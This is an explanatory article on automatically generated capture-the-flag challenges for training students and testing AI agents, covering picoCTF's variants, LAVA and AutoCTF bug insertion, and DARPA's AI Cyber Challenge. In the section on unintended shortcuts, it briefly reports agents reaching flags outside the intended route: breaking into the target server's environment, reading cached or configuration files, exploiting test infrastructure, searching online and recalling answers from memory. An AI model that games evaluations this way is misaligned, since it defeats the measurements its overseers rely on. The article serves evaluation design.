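# Automatically generated hacking challenges for testing AI agents

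## What a hacking challenge contains and what a generator must get right

Automatically generated hacking challenges are deliberately vulnerable programs, websites or networks that software builds with little or no help from human experts. Teachers have used them to train security students, and researchers now use them to test AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer and act on the results. The idea comes from capture the flag (CTF), a security contest in which players break into a vulnerable target to find a secret text, the flag, that proves they succeeded. The DEF CON hacker conference has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

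A challenge consists of one target and its description, flag and grader. A generator is a program, a language model, or a combination of the two that produces challenges automatically. An instance is one concrete challenge produced by a generator.

### Contests, categories and ranges

Contests come in two main formats. In a jeopardy contest, the more common one, organisers publish a set of separate puzzles, which teams solve in any order without interfering with each other. Each puzzle consists of files to download, a server to attack, or both, and each flag earns points. In an attack-and-defence contest, teams compete for control of machines that run vulnerable services, attacking other teams' machines while repairing their own. They typically collect points at regular intervals for every machine they hold. The rules usually require services to stay up, since a team could otherwise protect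 itself by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that public events rarely use this format because it is complex to set up and carries more security risk.

Jeopardy puzzles mostly fall into a few categories. Web challenges involve a flaw in a website, such as a failure to check user input before passing it to the database. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means taking control of a running program, often by corrupting its memory. In reverse engineering, the player must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Cryptography challenges involve weak or misused encryption, and forensics challenges involve finding information hidden in damaged files, disk images or recordings of network traffic. A "miscellaneous" category covers the rest.

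A cyber range is larger. It is an isolated network of machines for practising or testing attack and defence. The attacker breaks into one machine, finds something useful there, such as a stored password, and uses it to reach the next. Each compromise is called a hop. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, used two ranges in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). One simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. In a jeopardy challenge, the player usually gets a single target, already identified and with nobody defending it, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes. This makes the challenge easy to grade, but it leaves out much of what an intruder does, including moving from a compromised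 website into the network behind it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) lists that step among the skills that existing tests do not measure well enough.

### One challenge taken apart

Suppose a parcel company has a small website where customers log in and read their delivery receipts. A web challenge built on this site has six parts.

- The service is the website itself, a few hundred lines of code with a small database of customers and receipts.
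- The planted vulnerability is a missing check. The site makes sure that a visitor has logged in, but never checks that the receipt on request belongs to that visitor.
- The flag is a random string in the notes on the manager's receipt, which an ordinary customer should have no way to read.
- The grader is a short program that compares the player's answer with the stored flag.
- The container is a sealed package that holds the service and all the software it depends on, so that it starts in the same state on any computer.
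- The reference solution is a stored script that logs in as an ordinary customer, takes advantage of the missing check and prints the flag.

The player also gets a description, perhaps no more than the site's address and an instruction to find the flag.

Real test sets have much the same structure. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 challenges from professional-level contests, each with a description, starter files and an evaluator. One is a login page that requires several one-time passwords. Its files expose a username and password, and a bug in how the code compares values lets an attacker bypass the one-time passwords. The agent receives a copy of the source code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag exists only on the server. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) keeps the real flag in the same file as the description, but shows the model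 only the description and the other details it needs. Graders can be very simple. The one in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what attacking and defending agents cost to run, checks whether the submitted text contains the reference flag, ignoring case, and allows three attempts.

### Four tests for a generated challenge

A generator has to produce all these parts and make them fit together. Each instance should be solvable, realistic, non-trivial and of known difficulty.

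A challenge is solvable if an agent that takes all the right actions obtains the flag. The parcel site fails this test if its start-up script never loads the manager's receipt, because the site then looks normal but contains no flag. It also fails if the generator includes the ownership check, which a competent programmer would write but this challenge must omit. In both cases the grader records a failure and the evaluator blames the agent. Human-built challenges break too, often through age. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges from New York University's annual contest and validated 200 of them by hand, checking among other things that newer software versions had not made them impossible. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, the documentation of a testing package from the AI Security Institute, reports that a change to Kali Linux, the operating system that many evaluations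 give their agents, once made a whole group of tests unsolvable. The remedy is to run the reference solution in the finished environment and check that it obtains the flag. Zhang and colleagues do this automatically for every task.

Some challenges are more realistic than others. The parcel site's flaw is realistic, since real websites do omit ownership checks, but the site has only one page and one flaw, and its description tells the player there is something to find. Zhang and colleagues list three ways contest challenges differ from real targets. Players can finish them within days, whereas a real break-in may take longer. They involve a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, while a real system can have hundreds of thousands of files. And their flaws are put there on purpose, while most real vulnerabilities are accidents. Some challenges are made more realistic by using a CVE, a publicly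 disclosed vulnerability listed in the common international catalogue. Others copy a real mistake. One Cybench task, for example, hides its secret in a discarded version of a project's code, where careless programmers do leave passwords. Contest-style tests may still systematically overstate how well an agent would do in a real attack, as He and colleagues conclude.

A challenge is non-trivial only if solving it requires the skill it is meant to test. The parcel site would be too easy if, for instance, its menu linked to the manager's receipt. A shortcut, which lets the agent reach the flag without using the intended skill, is a worse failure. For example, the manager's password might be "manager", or the flag might remain in a log file that the agent can open. Random strings are safer flags than the jokes or plays on words that some challenges use, because a player who has recovered half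 of a joke or phrase can guess the rest.

Even careful teams have built challenges with unintended shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues at first ran the target server in the same environment as the agent, and separated the two after the agent opened a command line inside the server. In another case, an agent found the flag in data cached during set-up. They also recount that when OpenAI tested its o1-preview model, the model completed a broken challenge through a weakness in the surrounding infrastructure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered that agents had found the answer to a Cybench task in a configuration file. Running the reference solution would have caught none of these shortcuts, because it proves only that one route to the flag exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore inspected their agents' runs by hand. The problem also gets worse as agents improve, since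 the challenges test skill at finding unintended ways into a system. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues on these grounds that designing such a benchmark is a security problem.

Difficulty is the hardest of the four to establish. Small design choices change it a great deal. If the parcel company numbers its receipts 1, 2, 3, an attacker can easily exploit the missing check. If it uses long random identifiers instead, the attacker must first find the identifier of the manager's receipt, which is much harder. Contest organisers often assign points by judgement, as in the New York University challenges, which use a scale from 1 to 500. Many contests correct for misjudgement afterwards by making a challenge worth more if few teams solved it.

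Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time that the fastest human team in a contest needed. In their 2024 tests, none of eight models solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes without hints. At or below that limit, first-solve time predicted success much less well. The models succeeded in 31 of the 88 pairings of a model with a task, and all eight failed a forensics task that had taken people four minutes. The times can also be rough estimates. The researchers worked out the figure of 52 minutes for the one-time-password challenge from a chat announcement and a guess about when the organisers had released the task.

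A newly generated challenge has no contest history, so its maker has to estimate the difficulty in some other way, and experts do this badly. Hulin, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *AutoCTF*, ran a small contest for university teams and found that they had made it too hard. At one university, 15 to 20 students took part on the first day, and all but two then dropped out. For AI agents, the result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. The AI Security Institute, working with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount of computation, and then solve some tasks that no model had solved before.

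### Why evaluators need a series, and what wears it out

Evaluators like these challenges because solving one takes a long chain of actions in a working computer system, and a program can check the result. A multiple-choice exam can show that a model knows what a vulnerability is, but it shows much less about whether the model can find and exploit one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns against relying on such exams alone. It also says that an evaluation's scoring and difficulty should be open to inspection if its results will guide decisions about risk.

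A single challenge gives very little information because it is usually scored pass or fail. An agent that completes every step except the last gets the same zero as one that never started. Zhang and colleagues address this partly by splitting each task into smaller questions and giving partial credit. Another approach is to use a series of challenges that runs from easy to very hard, so that the point at which a model begins to fail indicates its ability. Cybench's first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, in fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale. Graded tests can also show change over time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across more than 30 models, success on tasks the AI Security Institute rates at "apprentice" level rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years.

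A series of challenges is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, because its scores then no longer separate a good model from a better one. Saturation has come quickly. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a benchmark on which solve rates for jeopardy challenges rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes results published by the AI Security Institute in February 2026, in which the best models solved almost all of the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones the institute's testers could build. Scores that high give only a lower bound on a model's ability.

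Contamination, a model's prior exposure to a challenge or its solution, also damages a series, because a solved challenge may show only that the model remembered or looked up the answer. Players habitually publish explanations of how they solved each puzzle. Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, collected 15,963 of these explanations, dating from 2012 onwards. A model that had read one about the parcel site could go straight to the manager's receipt. A paper by He and colleagues cites an experiment that found 71 cases of agents producing flags from memory, and excluding those cases lowered the mean success rate by 29%. Using challenges newer than the model does not fully solve the problem, since an agent with internet access can search for the solution during the test, as CAISI found.

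### What human construction costs

Saturation and contamination both create a need for new challenges, and paying skilled people to write them is expensive. The best available figures are historical and come from Hulin and colleagues, who examined the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had autonomous programs find and repair software flaws. One contractor, Kaprica Security, received $1.9 million and delivered 121 challenges, or about $15,000 each. Hulin and colleagues chose that contract because the other contractors had done additional work, which would have made the cost per challenge harder to isolate. Their own challenges for attack-and-defence contests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, cost more, at about $25,000 each to design, implement and test, because that format has more components to get working.

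At $15,000 per challenge, a set the size of Cybench would cost $600,000. Most contests don't pay this much because expert volunteers write the challenges in their spare time. But organisers can rarely reuse a challenge once players have published their solutions, so they need new ones for every event.

Writing the vulnerable program is only part of the work of making a challenge. Hulin and colleagues also count judging its difficulty, producing a sample solution and testing whether the judgement was roughly right, all of which take expertise. If a generator writes thousands of plausible websites but leaves these other tasks to people, they have to do them for every website.

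## 2013–2015: random variants of student competition problems

Hacking contests began generating challenges automatically to guard against copying. picoCTF is an online contest for middle and high school students that Carnegie Mellon University started in 2013. In 2014, 3,185 eligible teams with a total of 9,738 students worked on 66 challenges over 12 days, and the ten best teams won between $1,000 and $6,000. In an ordinary contest, every team gets the same challenge with the same flag, so any team can submit a leaked flag for points. The organisers therefore used programs to generate many variants of ten of the 66 challenges and gave different teams different variants. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes how this worked and what went wrong.

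### How picoCTF made its instances

One of the ten problems used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The 2013 contest had used a single version of this puzzle. A puzzle's author turns it into a generated one by writing two scripts, a generator and a grader.

The generator script receives an instance number and a random seed, a starting value that determines all the script's random choices. For the Caesar problem, it creates a flag, attaches it to the fixed text "thesecretpassphraseis", picks one of the 26 possible shifts and encrypts the result. If a problem comes with a web page or a program, the script fills the marked places in a template file with that instance's values.

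The grader script needs the flag for every instance. Most of the ten problems computed the flag from a hash of the instance number and a secret specific to that problem. A hash function always turns the same input into the same scrambled string, which a player can't predict without the secret. Both scripts could therefore compute the flag instead of looking it up in a database.

The first prototype gave each team a unique version of a problem by making a new instance whenever a team unlocked it, but the server couldn't keep up as the number of players grew. The organisers instead made 100 instances of each problem in advance and assigned teams to them at random. About 32 teams shared each instance, and any two teams had a 1% chance of getting the same one. The pool also let organisers withdraw an instance whose flag had leaked and move its teams to another.

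A later version of the picoCTF software derives its randomness from a global secret, the challenge's name and the instance number. ForAllSecure's *The Motivation And Design Behind Autogenerated Challenges* explains that this lets organisers repair a challenge during a contest without changing its flags, or renew every instance for the next contest by changing the secret.

In 2014, the organisers still had to manually set up any challenge in which players attack a running service. The ten generated problems were five cryptography puzzles, three web problems, one reverse engineering problem and one miscellaneous exercise. Few resembled a real target, and generating variants could not make them more realistic than their templates.

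### Changing the constants or changing the task

Burket and colleagues call all ten of these problems templated, meaning that the task stays the same in every instance and only the flag and perhaps other constants, such as the cipher's key, change. Copied flags are therefore useless, but a team can still explain its method to another team. Students also get little practice from extra versions, because the same steps solve them all.

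In a synthesized problem, the generator changes the task itself. The organisers built three prototypes. The first generated programs that each accept only input meeting a different set of conditions. In the second, players matched "gadgets", short fragments of existing code that an attacker can chain together, with what each one does. The third hid files inside various kinds of images.

They kept all three out of the contest because they could not be confident that the instances would be equally hard. A team that drew an easy instance would have had an unfair advantage in a competition with prize money. Evaluators of AI agents can avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same instances, but they still need to know how hard those instances are.

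At about the same time, Feng (2015), in *A Scaffolded, Metamorphic CTF for Reverse Engineering*, presented more varied challenges for a university course, which differ for each student and each time the course runs. Ladeira and Obelheiro (2019), in *Automatic Challenge Generation for Teaching Computer Security*, objected that some students could get a more complex version than others, which affects their scores and workload.

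### How much copying the variants revealed

The organisers could measure copying because different teams had different flags. They counted a submission as copied if it was wrong for the team's own instance but right for another. Of 127,412 submissions to the ten problems, 1,081 (0.8%) met this definition. They came from 460 teams, about 14% of all teams. After removing repeated attempts by the same team at the same problem, the organisers had 530 cases. In 68% of these, the team later solved the problem itself.

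The 0.8% figure understates how common copying was, because wrong guesses carried no penalty and made up 87% of all submissions. The 530 cases amount to about one attempt at copying for every 31 of the 16,604 correct answers.

Some of the 530 cases may not have been copying. In the problem with the most cases (165), players had to decrypt the lyrics of a Disney song and submit its title. Burket and colleagues found that suspicious answers were four times as likely as others to have spaces between words, and concluded that students had shared the titles by word of mouth. But a player who guessed a famous Disney song would also type the spaces, and would be counted as a copier if that song was the answer to another instance of the problem. The organisers found only three cases on a problem with a long random flag.

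Public leaks were easier to identify. Five days into the contest, a player began posting solution videos on YouTube, and wrong submissions of one of his flags rose sharply. Another flag leaked when a student asked for help on a programming forum and other users posted the decrypted message. That flag accounted for 47 of the 56 cases on its problem, and only 13% of the teams that submitted it went on to solve the problem. The variants limited the damage from both leaks, but a published method still works on every instance of a templated problem, so new flags only partly fix contamination.

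### Two failures that hand testing missed

A problem called ZOR asked students to decrypt a message encrypted by XOR with a one-byte key. XOR combines two bytes bit by bit, and combining any byte with zero leaves it unchanged. The generator chose each key at random from all 256 possible values, including zero. One of the 100 instances got zero as its key, so its message, including the flag, was left unencrypted.

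Each instance had a 1 in 256 chance of getting key zero, so the chance that at least one of 100 would get it was 1 − (255/256)^100, or about 32%. The organisers discovered the fault from the submitted answers. Most instances received about ten wrong answers for every right one, but the instance with key zero received more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

Running a reference solution would not have revealed the problem, because a script that tries every key also obtains the flag from this instance. The generator needed a separate check that the flag did not appear in the material given to players, or a rule against key zero.

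The Caesar problem had the same weakness in principle, since one of the 26 possible shifts leaves the text unchanged. If the generator drew from all 26, about four of its 100 instances should have been in plain text, though Burket and colleagues report none. Later generators choose shifts from 1 to 25, including the one used to train a language model in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025).

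The other failure was in the grading script for a web problem called Internet Inspection. The script was supposed to remove stray spaces and formatting tags from a player's answer before comparing it with the flag. Its author had misunderstood a standard Python function, so the script also removed a final "t" or "d". It therefore rejected correct flags ending in either letter, which affected about one instance in 13. The organisers had solved several instances by hand before the contest without noticing the error. They repaired the script about 30 minutes after the start.

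Testing more instances by hand would have been a slow way to find such faults. A tester who solves ten instances has about a 45% chance, or (12/13)^10, of missing a fault that affects one instance in 13. Getting that chance below 5% takes 38 instances, and that covers only one of the ten problems.

The contest's current software, documented in picoCTF's *cmgr*, can run a challenge's reference solution automatically. If the organisers ran that solution on every instance and submitted its answers to the grader that players use, they would catch a fault like the one in Internet Inspection.

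### Later trials in classrooms

Two later trials tested generated problems on university students. In *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (2022), Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues gave a homework assignment to a Czech security course with 207 students. Their generator used each student's identifier, such as an email address, to seed a personal set of usernames, passwords and network settings. They had learned to exclude guessable values from the random ranges. Passwords, for example, were numbers between 1300 and 2000, but never 1337, a favourite among hackers.

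The assignment nonetheless contained a shortcut. One task required students to intercept a secret sentence as it crossed the network. When the teachers picked four students at random to demonstrate their solutions, one admitted that he had instead opened the file on the server that contained the sentence. Three others finished the task in 58 seconds, when the fastest possible time was 45, and may have done the same. Each student had a different sentence, but the shortcut worked for all of them because it was part of the design their instances shared.

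Ladeira and Obelheiro tested whether a generator could add variety by combining simple techniques. In November 2017, they held two contests for 30 students at two Brazilian institutions. Their generator used eight techniques, such as encoding text or hiding it in an image, and could apply one to the output of another. It excluded redundant pairs, such as two Caesar ciphers in a row, which are equivalent to one Caesar cipher with a different shift.

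All 30 students solved the same types of problem in the first contest. In the second, 14 got new instances of the same combinations of techniques, while 16 got those techniques in new combinations. Scores improved overall, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.54).

This could mean that new combinations are no harder for someone who knows the techniques, but the test was too weak to show that. The groups were small, and 18 of the 30 students got full marks in the second contest, which left little room for a difference. Ladeira and Obelheiro call the comparison inconclusive.

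In the first contest, 28 students solved a problem meant to require decompiling a Python program, that is, recovering its source code. Some solved it without decompiling the program, using ordinary tools that print any readable text in a file. Only 12 solved a problem that combined a hidden image with a comment in one of a website's files, partly because students first had to work out which file mattered.

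### Does expert difficulty depend on surprise?

Burket and colleagues expected generated practice problems to be much more useful to beginners than to experts. Problems for beginners often include the name of the attack to use. In one picoCTF challenge, players were told to carry out a standard buffer overflow, which means writing more data to a reserved space in a program's memory than it can hold. Novices struggle mostly with learning the tools and getting the details right, so repeating the exercise with different numbers is good practice.

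They argue that expert challenges are usually hard because the player must discover something unusual, such as a rare vulnerability, an unexpected combination of vulnerabilities or a new twist on a familiar problem. A player who has discovered it can easily solve other instances built on the same idea, so a generator cannot reproduce the difficulty of the original.

People who write challenges largely agree that novelty matters. Venax's *How You Can Write CTF Challenges* (2025) treats a new idea as the mark of a good challenge. picoCTF's *Problem Developer Guidance* puts novel problems at around 400 to 500 points and teaching problems at around 100 to 200. picoCTF still used automatic generation in 2018, but *pico-Boo!*, by Owens, Fulton and colleagues, reports that members of the university's leading hacking team wrote some of the more novel and difficult problems. ForAllSecure promotes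 generation but concedes that it cannot automate placing subtle bugs and clever tricks. These sources show how experts design hard challenges, but they don't establish that hard challenges have to be designed that way.

Tests of AI agents offer some independent support. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that agents more often completed challenges that followed a standard pattern of attack, and struggled most when they had to discover something non-standard and keep track of many steps. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* describes something similar for web challenges. The problems that models failed to solve had no published precursor, and they stopped being difficult for models once someone explained the solution.

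But challenges can also be hard without being surprising. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs by five agent systems. In 58% of them, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but managed the task badly, for instance by forgetting a password it had found earlier. On a practice network where a successful attack took five to ten steps, the share was 79%. A generator can make a task longer without inventing anything. This kind of difficulty may not last either, since adding a component that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack cut the rate of such failures from 58% to 27%.

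The argument also assumes that the player remembers earlier instances. A student who has found the twist in one instance knows it in the next, but an AI agent normally starts each test with no memory of the others, so it must find the twist again each time unless its training data is contaminated. Even so, a hundred instances built on one twist mostly measure whether a model can find that twist, and are a much weaker test of its general ability than a hundred different challenges would be.

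Finally, the argument is about copying an existing idea and doesn't show that a program can't produce a new one. Unexpected combinations of vulnerabilities are on the list of things that make expert challenges hard, and a program can try many combinations. The Brazilian contests hardly tested this possibility, because they combined easy techniques and the students had just learned the tools for them.

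## 2016–2021: inserting exploitable bugs into existing programs

picoCTF's generators filled in templates, so their instances differed only in details. Another way to get variety is to take an existing program and have software insert a bug, a programming error, in a different place each time. Players then have to search the program for the bug as well as exploit it.

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) inserts bugs into existing programs. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) built it to test bug-finding tools rather than for contests. Measuring the share of bugs a tool misses requires programs with known bugs, which were scarce. An earlier team had spent about six months assembling 14 well-documented examples.

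### How LAVA inserts a bug

LAVA inserts bugs that cause C programs to read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The C language does not prevent such errors.

LAVA first runs the program on an ordinary input file and uses dynamic taint analysis, which labels each input byte and passes the label on to any value the program computes from it. It then looks for bytes that hardly affect which path the program takes, that the program has copied with little change, and that are still available in a variable. An attacker could set these bytes to almost anything without changing the program's path.

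One of the test programs was *file*, a Linux tool that reports what type of data a file contains. When *file* examines a Linux program, it uses the bytes that identify the processor type, because it reports that type. It ignores four bytes that give the position of an internal table, so those bytes are well suited for use in an inserted bug.

Next, LAVA picks an attack point, a later moment in the run when the program passes a memory address or a number to a function. It adds code that saves the unused bytes and, at the attack point, compares them with a fixed four-byte trigger value. If they match, the code adds them to the address or number, and the program may then read or write the wrong part of memory. Otherwise the program runs normally. A random value has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the trigger.

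Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on the original file and on a copy that contains the trigger value. It accepts the bug if the copy causes a crash that indicates a memory error. In the tests by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, the original file never caused such a crash.

Every accepted bug therefore comes with an input that proves it is real. Making code less safe does not by itself provide such an input. When the researchers replaced a safe text-copying function with a less safe one throughout bash, a Linux command-line program, bash crashed immediately. EvilCoder, a rival system from 2016, removes existing safety checks, but Hulin and colleagues point out that it cannot easily produce inputs that prove the resulting bugs are real.

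Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 randomly chosen candidate bugs in each of four programs:

| Program | Lines of C code | Candidate bugs | Confirmed in sample | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 10,809 | 17,518 | 38.7% | 16 seconds |
| readelf | 21,052 | 276,367 | 53.2% | 354 seconds |
| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 9.6% | 153 seconds |
| tshark | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 17.7% | 542 seconds |

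At these rates, the four programs could hold roughly 400,000 working bugs. That figure overstates how varied the bugs are, because each candidate is one pairing of unused bytes with an attack point. Two candidates can use the same input bytes but count separately because the program handles those bytes on different lines. The researchers defend counting them separately by arguing that a bug-finding tool has to reason differently about each.

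### Why a crash is not yet an exploit

A crash shows that a program has mishandled its memory, but to obtain a flag, an attacker usually needs to control what the bug overwrites and what it writes there. The original LAVA bugs offer very little control, because the value that triggers the bug also determines how far the address moves. Hulin and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could exploit one.

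Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt later used this gap in *Chaff Bugs* (2018), inserting thousands of harmless bugs into real software, including the web server nginx, to waste attackers' time. Some of these bugs can overwrite only data that the program never uses, and others can write only values known to be safe. At worst they crash the program, yet existing tools for judging crashes rated them exploitable.

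LAVA's triggering input is therefore only part of a reference solution for a CTF challenge. It proves that a player can reach the bug, but someone still has to show that the player can use the bug to get the flag.

### What AutoCTF changed

Hulin and colleagues adapted LAVA for AutoCTF, the 2017 university contest that was too hard for many players. In each challenge, players had to read a flag from a server's disk by exploiting a program running on that server.

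The first step was to add bug types that an attacker can exploit. One lets the attacker redirect the stack pointer, which holds the address of the program's current working data, to data the attacker has supplied. Another lets the attacker write chosen bytes at a chosen distance from an existing memory address. Modern operating systems make such attacks harder by placing code and data at random addresses, so each generated challenge also had a bug that reveals an address.

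AutoCTF also disguised the data flow. The original LAVA used two helper functions to save the bytes in a global variable and fetch them. A player who knew this could search for calls to those functions and ignore the rest of the program. AutoCTF's version passes the bytes from function to function as an extra argument, much as ordinary programs pass their own data.

Reusing a program also made the inserted code easy for players to find, because standard tools can compare two versions of a program and list the differences. Hulin and colleagues therefore scattered decoys, which they called chaff bugs, through each version. The decoys were crashes of the original LAVA type, so a comparison turned up many suspicious places and the player had to work out which one mattered.

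### The AutoCTF experiment

The contest used two small programs written for it. One, with 239 lines of code, stores and retrieves short texts. The other, with 364 lines, runs programs in a simple programming language. Once a developer had written a short configuration file, LAVA found 25,937 candidate bugs in the first program and 10,856 in the second. That is more than 100 candidates per line of the first program, which again reflects the number of possible pairings more than the number of different ideas for bugs.

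Each program became four challenges. LAVA generated two, one with each new type of exploitable bug, and people made the other two by hand. The hand-made bugs were more varied and included a missing check on file names, a memory write with a narrow range, an overflow, and the use of memory the program had already released.

Generating a challenge took about an hour, including adding the decoys and inspecting the result. Confirming that the bug was exploitable took several more hours because someone had to write an exploit by hand. The researchers wrote exploits for all but one challenge before release, and the winning team later solved that one.

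People took from a few tens of minutes to several hours to insert a bug by hand, so LAVA was not always faster. They were quickest when they had written the program themselves and slowest when the bug was subtle. Hulin and colleagues found that the AutoCTF challenges took far less work to make than those for earlier contests. But much of that reduction probably came from reusing two tiny programs, which also helped the people inserting bugs by hand.

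Four university teams registered for the week-long contest in May 2017, and one dropped out. The other three each solved at least one challenge, and the winners solved four of the eight. Teams solved both generated and hand-made challenges, which Hulin and colleagues took as a sign of "rough equivalence" between the two.

The results are too limited to support that. Three of the winning team's four solutions were for the 364-line program, which had two generated and two hand-made challenges. The team must have solved at least one of each, so the most uneven split possible was three to one. If all eight challenges had been equally hard, a split at least that uneven would still have occurred by chance in 34 of the 70 possible sets of four, or 49% of the time. Players also had less time for the later challenges, because the organisers released them over the course of the week, leaving seven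 days for the first ones but only one day for the last.

### What the players thought

The researchers interviewed six players. Several complained that the trigger values looked unrealistic, since a comparison with an arbitrary four-byte number stands out in the code. The decoys slowed few teams down, because players could usually tell that they were not exploitable. One player recognised the decoys as artificial but could not work out which bugs were exploitable, and found it "demotivating" to face so many useless crashes.

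When programs were reused, some players liked building on what they had already learned, while others wanted more variety. One disliked copying notes from one version to the next. Even so, all six said they would play again if the organisers put different bugs in the same two programs.

Players also disagreed about whether finding or exploiting the bugs was harder. One who had played in more than ten contests thought nearly all the difficulty was in exploiting them, because the programs were familiar. Hulin and colleagues observed that players took about ten times as long to exploit a bug as to find it. They believe that real attackers spend a larger share of their time searching, since real programs are much larger.

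This matters for setting difficulty because LAVA controls where a bug goes but not much of what makes it hard to exploit. Exploit difficulty also depends on the size of the compiled program, which determines how many code fragments an attacker can reuse, and on which system protections are switched on. Players usually relied on the same standard technique, so when a bug moved they had to find it again but could often exploit it in a familiar way, much as picoCTF's templated problems kept the same solution.

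LAVA is also limited in the bugs it can insert. It follows fixed rules that each require a precise definition of the flaw, unlike the language models that researchers later trained to insert bugs. Hulin and colleagues thought they could add some further memory errors and file-name flaws, but considered logic errors and weak cryptography much harder. The parcel company's missing ownership check is a logic error, so LAVA could not have produced it.

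LAVA also adds some bugs by accident. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues found that the code it inserts to save input bytes sometimes contains memory errors. The tools they were testing found some of these errors, so the researchers had to remove them and repeat the tests. In a contest, an accidental bug could be a shortcut. A flaw in the base program would be worse, because every challenge made from that program would share it.

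### How injected bugs compare with natural ones

Researchers soon began using LAVA's bugs to test fuzzers, which run a target program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) examined whether success on injected bugs carries over to natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Four targets came from the original LAVA test set, and the other 16 came from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest that mostly used improved versions of LAVA.

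Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs injected into the Rode0day targets. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in one image decoder. LAVA placed those bugs at the edge of the code that earlier tests had reached, and they came with no inputs known to trigger them, so some may be impossible to trigger.

The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them. This result overstates the difference between inserted and natural bugs. The researchers had left off the memory-error detector needed to notice most of the natural bugs. Another 17, in a network analysis tool, needed command-line options that the experiments never used. Natural bugs that survive in heavily tested software also tend to be hard to find, because testers have already removed the easy ones.

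The bugs' locations are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the steps that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In three programs with known natural bugs, about 85% of the 204 injected bugs were on the main path or one step away from it, including all of those in *file*. The two natural bugs in *file* that the fuzzers could have detected without the extra detector lay beyond at least two functions off the main path.

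LAVA places each bug along an execution path it has already recorded. This lets it prove that the bug is real, but also keeps the bug close to code that is easy to reach. Placing bugs at arbitrary points would spread them out, but without a guarantee that anyone could trigger them.

Attempts to make the triggers harder also had a weakness. Some later bugs require three values from the input to satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, where C is a fixed number. A fuzzer can set x and y to zero and then has to find only z. For one bug of this type, the median time to discovery ranged from about 100 seconds with one fuzzer to three days with another.

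A fuzzer's setup could matter even more. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own. It found 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the constants in the program, because the list included the trigger values. AutoCTF's players had noticed the same kind of constant by eye. A trigger that is nearly impossible to guess can thus be easy for a person or program to find in the code.

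Bundt and colleagues suggest keeping injected bugs, which take little effort to make and come with known answers, but placing them further from commonly used code and basing their triggers on the more complicated conditions that set off natural bugs. Hu and colleagues had reported a more basic obstacle in 2018, that they did not yet understand what makes a natural bug look realistic.

Inserting bugs by hand may not solve this. The hand-inserted bugs in the study were about as hard to find as those from the improved LAVA, though there were only four, all in one small program. The study also measured difficulty only for fuzzers. People and language models can read code, so a bug's distance from the main path may matter less to them.

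### Planted vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to hand-made bugs for its AI Cyber Challenge, a 2023–2025 contest for autonomous systems that use language models to find and repair vulnerabilities. The organisers copied real open-source projects and planted new vulnerabilities in the copies. In DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), programme manager Andrew Carney says that no person or language model had seen these flaws before. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), whose authors include organisers and the leader of the winning team, reports that people made most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, drawing inspiration from past bugs.

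The scored part of the AIxCC final had 63 planted vulnerabilities. The 24 projects ranged from a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million. One project was curl, a data-transfer tool. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the aim was to provide "actual and perhaps even realistic flaws".

To prove it had found a bug, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. It did not have to write an exploit. This let the organisers skip the step that had taken several hours per challenge in AutoCTF, but the contest therefore did not measure skill at exploitation.

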